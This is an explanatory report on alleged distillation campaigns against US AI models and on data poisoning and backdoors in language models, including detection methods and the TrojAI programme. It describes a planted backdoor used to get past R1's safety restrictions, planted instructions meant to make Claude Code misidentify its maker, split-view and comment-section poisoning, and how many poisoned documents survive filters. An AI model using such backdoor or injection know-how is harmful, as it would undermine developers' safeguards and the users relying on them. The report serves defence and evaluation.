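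The number of exchanges also overstates, by an unknown amount, how much training data the companies collected. In February Anthropic described a network of resold accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. In September it alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and kept the answers as training data. Moonshot's customers thought they were talking to its Kimi model. If the allegation is true, some of the 23 million exchanges were questions from real people, and a detector that looks for unnatural prompts would probably miss them.

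### What the government has alleged

The April White House memorandum was the first major US response to the companies' complaints, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). *AI Distillation Attacks*, by IAPS, a think tank that favours stronger action, notes that the memorandum also confirms the government has its own information about coordinated campaigns that come mainly from China.

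In July officials began to make claims about particular models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was "finding watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones (Fedasiuk 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). A watermark in this sense would be a provenance signal, and outsiders could verify it if the model's owner published the test. But it is unclear from Bessent's remark which models carried a mark, or whether he meant a deliberate mark or just a similarity in style.

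The next day Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's new Fable model to build Kimi K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching quickly between ways of reaching American models. According to Johnson, he did not explain how the government knew this. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

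Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. The dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot trained K3 from scratch on Fable's answers, but they don't rule out that Moonshot added some of those answers late in training. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so a company can start collecting data very quickly. A published lineage test comparing K3 with Fable would be better evidence than anything either side has offered so far. Moonshot describes K3 as an open model, which should make such a test easier for outsiders to run.

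In the September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's knowledge. They listed many of the American models involved and what the companies wanted from them. They also said MiniMax had used planted instructions to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. The advisory gave far more detail than the White House had, but the agencies did not publish the underlying records.

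Some details are also hard to reconcile with public release dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have got the period wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so Moonshot didn't need a fraudulent account to use it. These problems are a reason not to cite the lists as established fact, though they don't disprove the main accusation.

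### The reasons given for acting

Companies and officials say distillation is a security problem mainly because it wastes American investment, spreads models without safeguards, and helps a rival state.

The first reason depends on how much a student model gains from distillation. The agencies argue that distillation is the "core" of the accused companies' strategy, and that DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it excludes the cost of the data DeepSeek took. Mahmood also points to the gap between Chinese and American models, which has stayed at about seven months. He thinks independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce such a steady gap.

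Other specialists disagree. Toner (2026), who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, addresses the question in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. She sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models but finds it unclear how much this helps them, because distillation can speed up or replace some phases of training but can't reproduce a whole model. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, thinks Chinese companies have kept close to American ones partly through genuine innovation, and lists smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad among the other likely reasons. Fedasiuk attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. He expects that stopping distillation would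 slow Chinese progress but not end it.

Toner's position fits the public evidence best. The agencies infer how important distillation is from the scale of the campaigns, but scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, not how much the data improved their models. A steady gap could also come from engineers changing jobs or from published research. But Toner and Chan testified in April, before the much larger campaigns that Anthropic reported for the summer, so distillation may matter more now than it did then.

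The second reason concerns safeguards. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models probably won't keep the protections that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. If the developer then publishes the student model's parameters, anyone can run it. Kratsios gave a similar warning in the White House memorandum. This is plausible, since a student trained on answers about coding can learn to code without learning when to refuse. But Anthropic's February post presents the loss of safeguards as a prediction and reports no safety tests of the accused companies' models. A developer can also leave out safeguards without distilling anything.

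The third reason is national security. Anthropic says foreign laboratories can pass distilled abilities to armies, intelligence services and surveillance agencies. Anthropic and IAPS argue that distillation undermines US export controls on advanced chips, because a laboratory can copy abilities it lacks the computing power to develop. Anthropic also says that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, and that this strengthens the case for the controls. The two claims about chips can both be true if distillation needs far fewer chips than original research but more than the laboratories can easily get.

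Toner warns that focusing on distillation could draw money and attention away from other threats, including break-ins and disloyal employees. A company that pays for query monitoring by cutting its ordinary security could end up worse off.

### Denials and objections

China's government rejects the accusations. In July it insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). After the September advisory, the foreign ministry spoke of "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if the US acted against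 Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

The ministry is right about the technique, and the US agencies say the same in their advisory. But that does not address the allegation that the companies used false accounts to get around a ban on Chinese customers. The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot each did not answer at least one news organisation's request for comment before publication, which is not evidence for or against the allegation.

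Proving that the conduct happened does not settle whether it was illegal. Toner describes it as a breach of contract, because it violates the companies' terms of service. She thinks that recreating a competitor's training data through distillation could also count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means, but the question is open. IAPS wants Congress to amend the House bill on model extraction because, as drafted, it does not establish that extraction is trade-secret theft. Fedasiuk would punish the fraud but not the technique itself. That would also make it easier for a company to collect evidence, because it can document false identities and hidden routes from its own records, while proof of training is on the other party's computers.

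Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, since artists, authors and media organisations are suing AI companies for training on their work without permission. 404 Media made the point in January 2025, and Johnson repeats it in his report on the September advisory, *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* (2026). The companies can reply that reading public web pages differs from opening thousands of fraudulent accounts, though this may not satisfy authors whose books were used for training. The objection weakens the companies' complaint about lost investment, but it is irrelevant to whether the campaigns took place or whether the resulting models lack safeguards.

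The hardest objection to dismiss is that the accusers compete with the accused. Anthropic used its February disclosure to argue for export controls that would hold the accused companies back. The two governments are also rivals, and China issued its September denials ahead of planned talks with the US, according to the headline of ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The accusations could still be true, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reported similar methods being used against their separate systems. However, the companies share intelligence with each other and with the government. If the agencies relied heavily on the companies' reports, the September advisory does not independently confirm them.

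The focus on China is also a practical problem because a provider that looks only for Chinese accounts will miss attempts from elsewhere. Google and OpenAI have both reported such attempts.

### Why poisoning made the list

None of the federal documents attributes a poisoning campaign to a named company or country. The best-documented cases are fairly old, and most involve systems that kept learning from whatever the public sent them. NIST's taxonomy includes the ransomware attack on VirusTotal's classifier. In 2016 Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter, where users taught it to post racist abuse, and the company withdrew it within a day. Around the start of 2018, according to Google, spammers made several large attempts to retrain Gmail's filter by reporting their own spam as legitimate mail. Criminals and pranksters carried out these attacks, and the damage was visible in the systems'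 ordinary output.

Mahmood describes a more recent case involving a large language model. In 2025 a researcher planted manipulated text in public code repositories that he guessed AI companies were using for training. DeepSeek collected the text and trained R1 on it, creating a backdoor that the researcher could use to get past the model's safety restrictions. The operation cost almost nothing. DeepSeek has not published R1's training data, so outsiders have to infer the cause from the model's behaviour. The researcher meant the attack as a demonstration to make people take poisoning seriously, and Mahmood does not report that anyone was harmed.

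Mahmood asks what a well-funded intelligence service could do to American models if one person could do this to R1. He presents that as a future danger and cites no case of it happening. He bases his argument on experiments, including one in which a few hundred documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and on the amount of text that developers collect from the open internet.

Developers also depend on suppliers for training data. In April 2026 Toner told senators that hackers had just taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training datasets to leading American AI developers. She described this as theft and did not suggest that the hackers changed anything. But an intruder who can copy a supplier's files may also be able to alter them, and the supplier's customers would then train on the altered data. The 2025 federal data sheet addresses this kind of risk.

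Federal agencies now warn about extraction largely because of campaigns they believe have happened, and about poisoning mainly because researchers have shown it can work. Part of the difference comes from what a victim can see. An extraction campaign sends millions of queries to the provider's own servers, so the provider can count them and accuse someone of sending them. A poisoning attack may consist of a few pages among trillions of words, and a backdoor does nothing noticeable until someone uses the trigger. The short list of known poisoning incidents is therefore only weak evidence that poisoning is rare, though it gives no reason to think poisoning is common.

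How an organisation should prioritise these attacks depends on whether it provides models or only uses them. Google says that extraction threatens developers and service providers, including businesses that offer custom models such as one tuned for financial analysis, more than ordinary users. A company that only uses other people's models has little to lose from extraction, but it could still end up with a poisoned model.

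## Finding poisoned data before training

When outside data arrives, a data team can check where it came from and whether anyone has altered it. The team can then filter the collected data for suspicious examples. The checks on arrival are exact and take little effort, but they don't show whether the data will do harm. Filters address that question but are far less reliable.

### Records, hashes, signatures and quarantine

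The first step is to record where each dataset came from. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the joint information sheet on training data, recommends keeping these records in a signed, append-only ledger, so that people can add entries but can't change old ones undetected. If a problem appears in a model later, the team can use the ledger to find who supplied the bad data and which other models were trained on it.

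A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter in the file produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string. The supplier publishes the string, and the team recalculates it from the downloaded copy. If the two strings differ, the team discards the file. A digital signature also identifies who approved the file, because only the holder of a private key can produce it. The agencies want suppliers to sign the original data and anyone who revises it to sign the revision. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, they want the team to abort the run and audit the whole database.

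Quarantine means keeping new data separate from approved data until someone has examined it. The agencies ask organisations to verify a dataset before taking it in, and not to store anything suspicious. They also suggest asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. A supplier who has barely checked can truthfully sign this, so the certificate shows little unless it describes how the supplier checked.

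A matching hash proves that the file has not changed since someone calculated the hash, and a valid signature proves that the key holder approved that version. Neither proves that the data was clean when it was hashed or signed. If the city office's archive already contained the "marigold" letters when the archivist signed it, the poisoned letters will pass the signature check along with the rest.

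### Datasets that change after publication

Hashes matter most for datasets that contain only links. Publishers of large image collections often release a list of web addresses and captions and leave users to download the pictures, because storing the pictures would be expensive and could infringe copyright. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that anyone who buys an expired domain can change the pictures at addresses that the dataset still lists. The person who compiled the dataset and the person who trains on it then see different content, so the researchers called this split-view poisoning.

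"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that $60 worth of expired domains would have given a buyer control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large image collections. The researchers bought some expired domains, served no pictures from them, and logged more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test, they replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M, and a model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen image in 60% of attempts. They also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset and found none.

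After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing SHA-256 hashes of the images. Checking the hashes stops split-view poisoning, but it also discards harmless data, because resizing an image changes its hash. The researchers had an original copy of a 2018 collection of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded 62% of the images still online. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can make a poisoned image that passes the check.

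A reviewer should ask what a dataset's hashes cover and whether anyone checks them. One LAION release had hashes of the links and captions, which could not reveal whether an image had changed. Two older face datasets included image hashes, but nearly all the download scripts people used didn't check them. A log of rejected files is better evidence of checking than a statement that the dataset "includes hashes".

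Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because it publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule. An attacker can make a bad edit shortly before a snapshot, which keeps the edit even if moderators soon fix the live page. The researchers estimated that someone could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, assuming no other obstacles, such as limits on editing. Checking a hash would not reveal the poisoning, because the hash would be computed from the already poisoned snapshot. Quarantining each article for a day instead of five minutes, then applying the moderators' corrections, would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

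Ordinary web crawls have no trusted original to compare against and no moderators to correct them. The NSA and its partners suggest trusting a piece of content only if it appears on many sites, and advise organisations that can't vet web-crawled data not to use it. Developers of large language models are unlikely to stop using web data, so they depend on filters.

### How filters pick out suspect examples

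The simplest filters are outlier tests. The team measures properties of each example, such as its length or how poorly a language model predicts its text, works out what is normal for the collection, and flags the examples furthest from that. In the city office's files, this would catch a letter full of random characters but miss a fluent letter about a gas leak that mentions marigolds. Outlier tests also raise false alarms, because real collections contain plenty of unusual but harmless material, such as tables and computer code.

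Near-duplicate search looks for examples that resemble each other too closely. The usual method, MinHash, cuts each document into overlapping runs of a few words and boils these down to a short list of numbers. The more runs two documents share, the more of their numbers match. *FineWeb2* (2025), a description of a large multilingual web dataset, gives typical settings: runs of five words, and 14 groups of eight numbers per document. Two documents become a suspected pair if all eight numbers match in at least one group. If s is the share of their combined distinct runs that appears in both documents, the chance of this is

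1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which comes to about 92% when s is 0.8 but only 5% when s is 0.5. The developers keep one document from each cluster of duplicates, so an attacker who posts the same page 250 times may end up with one copy in the training set. Substantially reworded copies will mostly survive.

Some developers add further checks for duplicates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes exact copies by hash, finds pairs of possible near-duplicates with MinHash, and then counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes a small model for phones and similar devices, reports comparing documents by meaning as well, and removing 11.6% of the text as duplicates. Both teams were trying to improve training, so any poisoned data they removed was a side effect.

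Activation clustering checks training data using a model trained on it. According to *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), a poisoned network gives clean and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons. For example, it labels an ordinary letter "routine" because of its content, and a poisoned one "routine" because it contains the word "marigold". The team trains a network on the suspect data and records the activity in its last hidden layer for every example with a given label. It then compresses these records to a few dimensions and splits them by similarity into two groups, one of which may be the poisoned examples.

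The splitting step always produces two groups, even if the data is clean, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. The team therefore needs another way to decide whether either group is poisoned. The same survey notes that clean and poisoned examples may not separate when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel.

### Spectral signatures, with an example

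Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the two groups with a score for each example. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, record the network's internal representation of every example, a list of numbers R(xᵢ), and subtract the average, R̄. This "centres" the representations.
3. Find the direction v in which the centred representations vary most. Mathematicians call this the top singular vector.
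4. Score each example by how far it lies along that direction, squared: τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain from scratch. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the team thinks likely.

Suppose the city office has six letters labelled "routine", and its network represents each one with two numbers. The average is (3, 4). The centred values vary most in the first number, so v is (1, 0), and each letter's score is the square of its first centred number.

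| Letter | Representation | Centred | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library hours | (1, 5) | (−2, 1) | 4 |
| Bin collection | (2, 2) | (−1, −2) | 1 |
| Parking permit | (2, 3) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Lost umbrella | (2, 5) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| Park bench | (3, 5) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Gas leak, with "marigold" | (8, 4) | (5, 0) | 25 |

The poisoned letter gets by far the highest score. If the office expects at most one poisoned letter, the rule is to remove 1.5 letters, rounded up to two, so the office also removes the innocent letter about library hours.

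In the original experiments, 250 mislabelled pictures among 5,000 genuine ones were enough to make a model misclassify over 90% of pictures that contained the trigger. Filtering often removed every poisoned picture. But *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) described a different attack, and the method found none of the poisoned pictures in most of the cases tested.

The mathematical guarantee also becomes less useful when poison is rare. Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the squared distance between the averages of the clean and poisoned groups is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. The averages must therefore be about 11σ apart when 5% of the data is poisoned, and about 2,450σ apart when one example in a million is. The method could still work with less separation, but the proof doesn't cover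 that case.

### Influence estimates

Influence estimation traces a model's behaviour back to its training data. The team picks a test input, estimates how removing each training example would change the model's answer, and ranks the examples by the size of the effect. Retraining the model without each example in turn would be far too slow, so researchers approximate the effect mathematically.

Influence estimates work well for someone who already knows the trigger. If the office tests a letter containing "marigold", the poisoned letters should rank near the top, but if it tests only ordinary letters, the poisoned ones will have little effect and won't stand out in the ranking. Tran and colleagues noted in 2018 that influence estimates might catch poison that lowers general accuracy but don't directly apply to backdoors. Developers now use the technique for another purpose. *MobileLLM-R2*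 scores training samples by their estimated effect on the abilities its developers want, but those scores don't measure the samples' effect on abilities an attacker wants.

### How filters perform on language-model data

The 2018 methods are poorly suited to language models. Activation clustering and spectral signatures both compare examples that share a label, and web text for pre-training has no labels. Both methods also require a model trained on the suspect data, which is expensive if the model is large. Researchers still work on them for narrower uses. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models that analyse program code, where labels are available.

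Detection methods have done poorly on fine-tuning data, the smaller datasets that developers use to adapt a trained model. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary mathematics problems and answers. The researchers ran three text outlier detectors on the questions, the answers and both together, and also asked a language model to judge the quality of each example. Most of these configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which were well written and on topic, so there was little for an outlier test or a quality judge to detect.

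In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how much poison gets through the cleaning that developers already do on pre-training data. They simulated malicious comments on web pages, without posting any, and ran the pages through an openly published pipeline. Of the 181,857 pages they scanned, 3.4% had comment sections. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying these three rates gives a chance of about 0.13% that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data. Deduplication made no difference.

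The filters passed 5.5% of the poisoned pages and 7.2% of the pages with ordinary comments. They therefore rejected 94.5% of the poisoned pages, but this is not a detection rate, because they also rejected 92.8% of the innocent ones. The filters were removing poor web pages and barely distinguished poisoned pages from innocent ones. A supplier who reports only the share of documents its filters removed has therefore given almost no evidence about poisoning.

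Graf and colleagues suggest using provenance inside the page by stripping out comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to sites where anyone can post anonymously, and comparing successive crawls to see what visitors have added. They also tested having a language model rewrite web text before training. The rewriting removed the signal from crude poison such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived.

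More aggressive filtering discards more good data. *TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for data that combines media such as text and images, warns that the filter may remove more from some sources than others and that removal does not prove a contributor meant harm. It therefore tests the filter on clean collections as well. The NSA and its partners call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods, but they say developers should ideally provide evidence, such as test results, that their filters work.

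### The finding that 250 documents can be enough

The accuracy a filter needs depends on how much poisoned data can get through without compromising the model. Researchers used to express this amount as a share of the training data, commonly 0.1%. For a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, that would be hundreds of millions of tokens, so larger models seemed harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double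 that amount. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. Each document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The team compared the perplexity of the model's output (how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

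The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on the 13-billion-parameter model even though that model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

In smaller experiments, too, the number of poisoned examples determined success, and their share of the data hardly mattered. In one, the team resumed training an existing model, Pythia, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The result was the same when the team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In a language-switching test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success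 rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes.

This undercuts advice that the NSA and its partners gave in May 2025, five months before the study. They recommended adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. Souly and colleagues found that mixing extra clean data in with the poisoned data gave little or no protection. Training on clean data after the poisoned data did weaken the backdoor, sometimes to almost nothing.

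### Limits and later evidence

The figure of 250 is specific to this experiment. The team tested nothing between 100 and 250, so the true threshold could be lower. The threshold also depends on the training settings. In one GPT-3.5 test, changing the learning rate, which controls how much the model adjusts at each step, raised the number of examples needed from 20 to 90. Gibberish is also easy to teach a model to produce, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data.

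The study also didn't show that the gibberish backdoor would survive commercial post-training. In a small simulation with the language-switching backdoor, further training cut the success rate to nearly zero in Pythia and below 30% in GPT-3.5. However, this training directly opposed the planted behaviour by teaching the models to answer German questions in English, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't target it that precisely.

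Developers also now train on trillions of tokens, far more than the study used. *Gaperon* (2025) describes this scale as largely unexplored. Its developers put harmless triggers into the training data of their English-French models so that other researchers could study the effects.

Later fine-tuning experiments support the principle but not the earlier estimate of how many poisoned examples are needed. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden tool-use behaviour in a 4-billion-parameter model. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. No run succeeded with fewer than 750, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter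 one, so a larger model may be easier to poison.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to using 250 documents as a general threshold. The team trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that operate a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, poisoning 0.1% of the data, or about 500,000 documents, made one 4-billion-parameter agent do this at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of test prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that Souly's team needed, the figure was 1.4%. The low-dose tests used a single training run each, so their exact figures are uncertain.

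In the same study, when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the 0.1% dose worked on 92.7% of prompts, and post-training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. The attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model. The most effective poison was written as ordinary prose, which is hard for a filter to detect.

Graf and colleagues saw the opposite trend with size. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over another, and the larger models kept less of the bias after clean fine-tuning. The two teams planted different behaviours, so we can't tell from either trend what would happen in a frontier model. Developers should plan around the number of poisoned documents, but nobody yet knows how many it would take to plant the behaviours they would fear most.

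### How many poisoned documents get past a filter

If an attacker plants N poisoned documents and a filter catches a share r of them, N(1 − r) survive. A filter that catches 99% of 25,000 planted documents leaves 250, enough to install the gibberish backdoor in every model Souly's team tested. The table gives the number an attacker would have to plant for 250 to survive.

| Share caught (r) | Planted documents that leave 250 |
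|---|---|
| 0% | 250 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 |

The threshold of 250 applies only to the setting studied. If a behaviour takes 1,000 poisoned examples to implant, as in *SilentCall*, an attacker would have to plant 100,000 to get enough past a filter that removes 99% of them.

A good filter is still worth having because it multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs. By the estimate from Graf's team, getting 250 poisoned comments into a training set would take roughly 190,000 attempts. A filter that caught 99% of poisoned comments would raise this to about 19 million, if it worked equally well on those that had passed the earlier stages. Needing that many attempts might deter a lone prankster, but perhaps not a government.

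The formula also treats r as a fixed property of the filter, but in practice r depends on the poison. A filter may catch nearly all the documents written to one pattern or none of them, depending on whether it recognises the pattern. A team can estimate r by planting harmless test documents of several different designs in a copy of its data and counting how many get through. It should report the result for each design, because a filter that catches 99% of gibberish and 0% of fluent prose could still have a respectable average.

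## Testing a trained model for a backdoor

A buyer who never sees the training data has to test the finished model instead, looking either for the trigger or for signs of a backdoor that can be detected without it. Most methods require the model's parameters, so a buyer with only API access will have to ask the supplier to run them.

Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020 with this kind of buyer in mind. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme's methods and results.

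### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, searches for triggers in image classifiers. It relies on the fact that a trigger is a shortcut. To make a clean traffic-sign model label every picture "speed limit", someone would have to change a large part of each picture. In a backdoored model, a small sticker may be enough. The method has three steps:

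1. Choose a class and search for the smallest patch that makes the model put any picture in that class. The search uses gradients, which show how a slight change to each pixel would affect the output, to improve the patch a little at a time.
2. Repeat the search for every class and record the size of each patch.
3. Check whether any patch is unusually small.

*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the rule for the third step. The tester calculates an anomaly index for each class and suspects any class that scores above 2:

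anomaly index = |patch size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The constant makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations. Suppose a model has seven classes and the patches cover 55, 57, 58, 60, 62, 64 and 8 pixels. The median is 58 and the MAD is 3. The 8-pixel patch is 50 pixels from the median, and the MAD times the constant is 4.45, so the patch's index is 50 ÷ 4.45, or about 11. None of the others exceeds 1.4.

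About 5% of ordinary values would be far enough from the median to have an index above 2, half of them on the small side. If patch sizes in a clean model were independent and followed a bell curve, a model with 43 classes would have roughly a two-in-three chance of at least one false alarm. *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) describes an index above 2 as a 95% chance that the model is an outlier, which is easy to misread as a 95% chance of a backdoor.

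The rule also misses some backdoors. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* reports a test in which a backdoor with several target classes produced a highest index of only 1.65, so Neural Cleanse classified the model as clean.

Searching can also be slow. In a TrojAI round on object detection, where a model locates several objects in a picture, existing methods took an average of 50 hours per model, far over the 10-minute limit. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut the time per model to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising classes and regions.

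Text is harder to search than images because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. For small text classifiers, researchers handled this by optimising a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary and gradually forcing the weight onto one of them. Chatbots are harder to search than classifiers because an attacker could make a chatbot produce any text, rather than one of a short list of possible outputs.

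BAIT, another method from the Purdue team, therefore searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. The tester takes a set of ordinary prompts, forces the model to begin its answer with a particular token, records the most likely continuation, and repeats this for every token in the vocabulary. The continuation normally depends on the prompt, so if the model continues with the same text almost regardless of the prompt, that text may be the planted output. Reese and colleagues report that BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods adapted to the task. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

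### Classifiers trained on other models

A tester can also train a classifier to sort whole models into clean and backdoored. The tester collects models of both kinds and trains the classifier on summaries of their parameters, such as the mean, the spread and the largest values in each layer. To test a new model, the tester calculates the same figures, and the classifier estimates the probability that the model has a backdoor.

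A backdoor can leave a simple trace in the weights of a model's last layer. If a trigger sends every input to one class, a much wider range of internal signals has to lead to that class than to the others, and the weights leading to it may add up to an unusually large total. A team at the University of California San Diego looked for such totals with a standard statistical test for outliers.

These classifiers are fast once trained. In one TrojAI round on malware detectors, a classifier checked all the test models in about ten minutes with an AUC of 0.99. But its AUC was only 0.75 on object detectors, where trigger reconstruction reached 0.93. Accuracy tends to fall as models grow, because large models have many spare parameters and the changes that create a backdoor can be small and scattered.

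Testing is easier if the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, because the tester can subtract the original parameters and examine only what changed, provided the original is trustworthy. Many buyers are in this position because suppliers often adapt open models. However, the test gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor, not a trigger that the buyer could show to the supplier or use to confirm the finding.

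### What TrojAI found

IARPA wanted software that could "quickly, accurately, and robustly detect Trojans in AIs before they are deployed", where "Trojan" means a backdoor. NIST ran the tests with several partner laboratories. They built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, for tasks ranging from reading traffic signs to answering questions.

In each round, NIST released some labelled models for research teams to study and kept others hidden on its own servers. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran without internet access so the teams couldn't examine the hidden models by hand. Many rounds also had a second hidden set, which NIST used to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the first. Over time NIST released fewer labelled models, since a real buyer is unlikely to have hundreds of them.

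The table gives the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues report for trigger reconstruction and related methods in selected rounds.

| Round | Task | Models in the main hidden test set | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 100 | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Classifying images | 288 | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of text | 504 | 0.95 |
| September 2021 | Answering questions from a text | 360 | 0.92 |
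| February 2023 | Detecting objects in images | 185 | 0.93 |
| February 2024 | Spotting malicious network traffic | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 1.00 |

NIST concluded that the backdoors in the language models were very easy to find, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The triggers were fixed phrases that produced fixed answers, and the models had memorised them. Given the word "mercury", for example, a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the other two words. The score is still unlikely to be luck, because if half the 12 models were backdoored, random scores would separate them perfectly only once in 924 attempts.

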